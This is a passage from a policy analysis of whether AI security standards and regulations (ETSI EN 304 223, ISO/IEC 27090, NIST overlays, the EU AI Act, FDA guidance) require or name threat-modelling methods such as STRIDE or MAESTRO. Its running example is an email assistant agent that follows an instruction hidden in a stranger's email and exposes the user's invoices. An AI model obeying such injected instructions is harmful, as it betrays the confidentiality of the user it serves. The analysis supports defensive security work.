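ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is already finished and contains the clearest requirement for threat modelling in any of the AI texts. Under the standard, developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". They must also apply their threat modelling process when a new or updated setting creates a security risk. If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell operators, who can then include it in their own threat models.

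The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but its provision on threat modelling gives only data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples. A team that used those three as a checklist would miss the hidden instruction in the email assistant.

ISO/IEC 27090 will offer advice on security threats to AI systems. The paper on *STRIDE-AI* cites it as a final draft still under development. The standard is unlikely to make a method compulsory, because the draft's title calls it "guidance" and ISO's guidance documents contain recommendations rather than requirements. The paper already describes the reports from its assessment tool as "aligned with" the standard.

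NIST is still working on the security of AI agents. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls, called overlays, drawn from its general catalogue of controls for information systems. The overlays cover five ways of using or developing AI, two of which involve agents. One optional control in the catalogue requires a supplier to perform threat modelling, and leaves a blank for the customer to specify the "tools and methods". A US agency that writes "STRIDE" in the blank makes STRIDE compulsory for that supplier, without any change to the catalogue. NIST's November 2026 draft on attacks against machine learning defines common terms but contains no such requirement.

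### Do rules leave the method open?

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it require threat modelling or an equivalent? | Does it name a framework? | Is the naming binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Issued February 2026; non-binding | Recommends it; a statute requires security processes | Only through a playbook in a footnote | No, a reference |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published August 2021 | Yes, as threat scenarios | EVITA, TVRA, PASTA and STRIDE | No, examples |
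| NIST's SSDF | Version 1.1 published in 2022; draft update from December 2025 | Recommends risk modelling | Microsoft's development lifecycle, but not STRIDE | No, a reference |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | In force; high-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, as risk analysis | No | Not applicable |
| prEN 18282 | In preparation | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
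| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025; voluntary | Yes | ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange | No, references |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Final draft when cited in May 2026 | Unlikely, as it is guidance | Depends on the final text | Unlikely |
| NIST's overlays for AI | In development since August 2025 | Can do so through an optional control | A blank for the customer to fill in | Only if the customer fills it in |

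All the finished texts in the table leave the choice of threat-modelling method open, and not all of them require threat modelling. The FDA and NIST only recommend it, and the AI Act requires a risk analysis without calling it threat modelling. ETSI's standard explicitly requires threat modelling, but following the standard is voluntary.

Rules are often more specific about threats than about methods. R155 has a compulsory list of threats, and Article 15 names several kinds of attack. A threat catalogue such as OWASP's resembles these lists, so it may be easier to write into law than a set of prompts such as STRIDE. So far, however, regulators have mostly written their own lists. The payment-card industry cited OWASP's guidelines, but as an example.

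### How an example becomes a requirement

The best documented case for STRIDE comes from ETSI's guide to applying its AI standard, published in May 2025 for an earlier version of the standard. The guide suggests that an organisation building a chatbot should provide a standard threat modelling template, "e.g. STRIDE or PASTA", and fill it with threats from ATLAS or OWASP's AI Exchange. It also recommends a policy requiring a formal review of the threat model before each major deployment. ETSI stresses that organisations can meet the standard in other ways.

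One of the guide's imaginary organisations is a hospital that builds a chatbot for health advice and appointments. STRIDE could become compulsory for one of its suppliers in four steps:

1. The hospital adopts ETSI's standard, which requires it to analyse threats.
2. It follows the guide's example and chooses a STRIDE template.
3. Its managers refuse to approve any AI system without a completed template.
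4. Its purchasing department sends the same template to the company that supplies the language model.

The supplier must now use STRIDE to win the contract, although ETSI's standard does not mention it. The first three steps follow the guide closely. The fourth goes beyond it, because the guide tells organisations to ask suppliers for evidence that they follow the whole standard, not for a threat model in a particular format. Nobody has counted how often buyers require a particular format.

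ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a car maker and its suppliers to agree on how to divide the security work between them. The car maker could use this agreement to insist on its own threat-modelling method, and a supplier with several customers might then have to use a different method for each.

Auditors can have the same effect without intending to. They can't observe whether people thought carefully about threats, so they ask for a document. If they already know how to check STRIDE tables, a company has a reason to produce one. The FDA's request for a rationale may add to this pressure, since a familiar method is easier to defend than an obscure one. Automated audits could increase it further, because software can easily check whether all six STRIDE categories contain an entry, but not whether the entries are any good. ETSI's specification for continuous auditing of AI systems is meant to turn broad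 legal requirements into "actionable assessment criteria", with evidence collected automatically.

Formal certification against ETSI's standard may come later. In January 2026, the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that ETSI was developing a way to assess conformity, and that the UK government would align its voluntary code with the standard. If assessors receive a model answer that uses STRIDE, many companies will probably copy it.

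Training can also help a framework become standard, and here the catalogues have an advantage over STRIDE. ETSI's standard requires organisations to include AI security in their staff training. The guide suggests teaching OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications to people who build chatbots, and ATLAS and the AI Exchange to those who build fraud detection systems. A company can follow this advice without teaching STRIDE.

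Governments can also turn voluntary documents into requirements directly. The FDA's quality rules for manufacturers, in force since 2 February 2026, incorporate ISO 13485 by reference, so manufacturers must now follow that standard by law. Purchasing rules can do the same but are easier to reverse. From 2022, US policy required software suppliers to federal agencies to attest that they followed practices drawn from the SSDF. The government withdrew the general requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide.

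No law, formal standard, public tender or certification scheme seems to require MAESTRO or give it as an example. ETSI published its guide only three months after MAESTRO appeared, so its absence there is not surprising. The Cloud Security Alliance could change this through its assurance programme, STAR, in which suppliers answer a standard questionnaire about their security. If the Alliance added a MAESTRO analysis to the questionnaire, suppliers would have to produce one whenever a customer insisted on STAR.

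### Should a rule name one method?

The main argument for naming a method is that it would make assessments easier to compare. Abouelnaga and Jakobs use EVITA, a method from the car industry, to analyse an attack in which someone tampers with roadside equipment to broadcast false speed limits. The attack's risk level is 5 for safety, 4 for financial loss and 6 for the operation of the vehicle, on a scale from 0 to above 7. The car industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 uses a risk scale from 1 to 5, and has four grades of severity where EVITA has five. The standard lets companies use their own scales and convert the results, so two companies could analyse the same attack with different methods and report different risks.

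A single method would also make audits cheaper, because auditors would need to learn only one, and it would let small companies start work without comparing frameworks. But much of the difficulty in the car example comes from the scoring. A rule could specify one risk scale and still let each company decide how to look for threats.

The first argument against requiring a particular framework by law is timing. The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, almost eight months before MAESTRO appeared and about two years before PHANTOM-B, so legislators could not have named either one. Laws also tend to fix a particular edition of a document. The FDA's 2026 rules incorporate the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which may be reasonable for quality management. A rule that fixed the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 would have been out of date within two years.

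Regulators also lack the evidence to choose well. A rule naming one method would make a fair comparison harder, because companies would have little reason to try the others. It would also give the owner of that method a captive market for training and tools.

Another risk of requiring a particular method is that a team can comply without analysing the threats well. The student teams in the 2015 experiment missed most of the threats on average, yet an auditor who checked only that they had applied the required method would have passed them all. Leaving the method open does not prevent this, since a team can fill in any template carelessly. But a company that has to justify its choice, as the FDA asks, must at least consider whether the method suits its product.

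The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, found that its threat modelling had missed some of the harm that digital credentials, such as government-issued identity documents on a phone, can cause. *From Brussels to Geneva* (W3C, 2026) explains that contributors noticed this when they reached the last of the four questions, whether they had done a good enough job. Someone who can't obtain a credential may lose access to a public service they are entitled to, even if the technology is secure and works as intended. W3C has since experimented with starting from harms to people and working backwards to their causes. A rule that required only STRIDE would not have stopped W3C from doing this, but a less conscientious organisation could have used the rule as an excuse to stop before considering these harms.

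Regulators could get some of the benefits of a common method by standardising what a team records about each threat. ISO/SAE 21434 already does this with its three required details. For the email assistant, the asset would be the user's invoices, the property would be confidentiality, and the cause would be the agent following an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. A team could write the same entry whether it found the threat with STRIDE, MAESTRO, PHANTOM-B or no framework at all, and an auditor could compare it with entries from other companies. The auditor could not tell from the entry which threats the team had missed, and would still need to test the system or ask somebody else to analyse the design.
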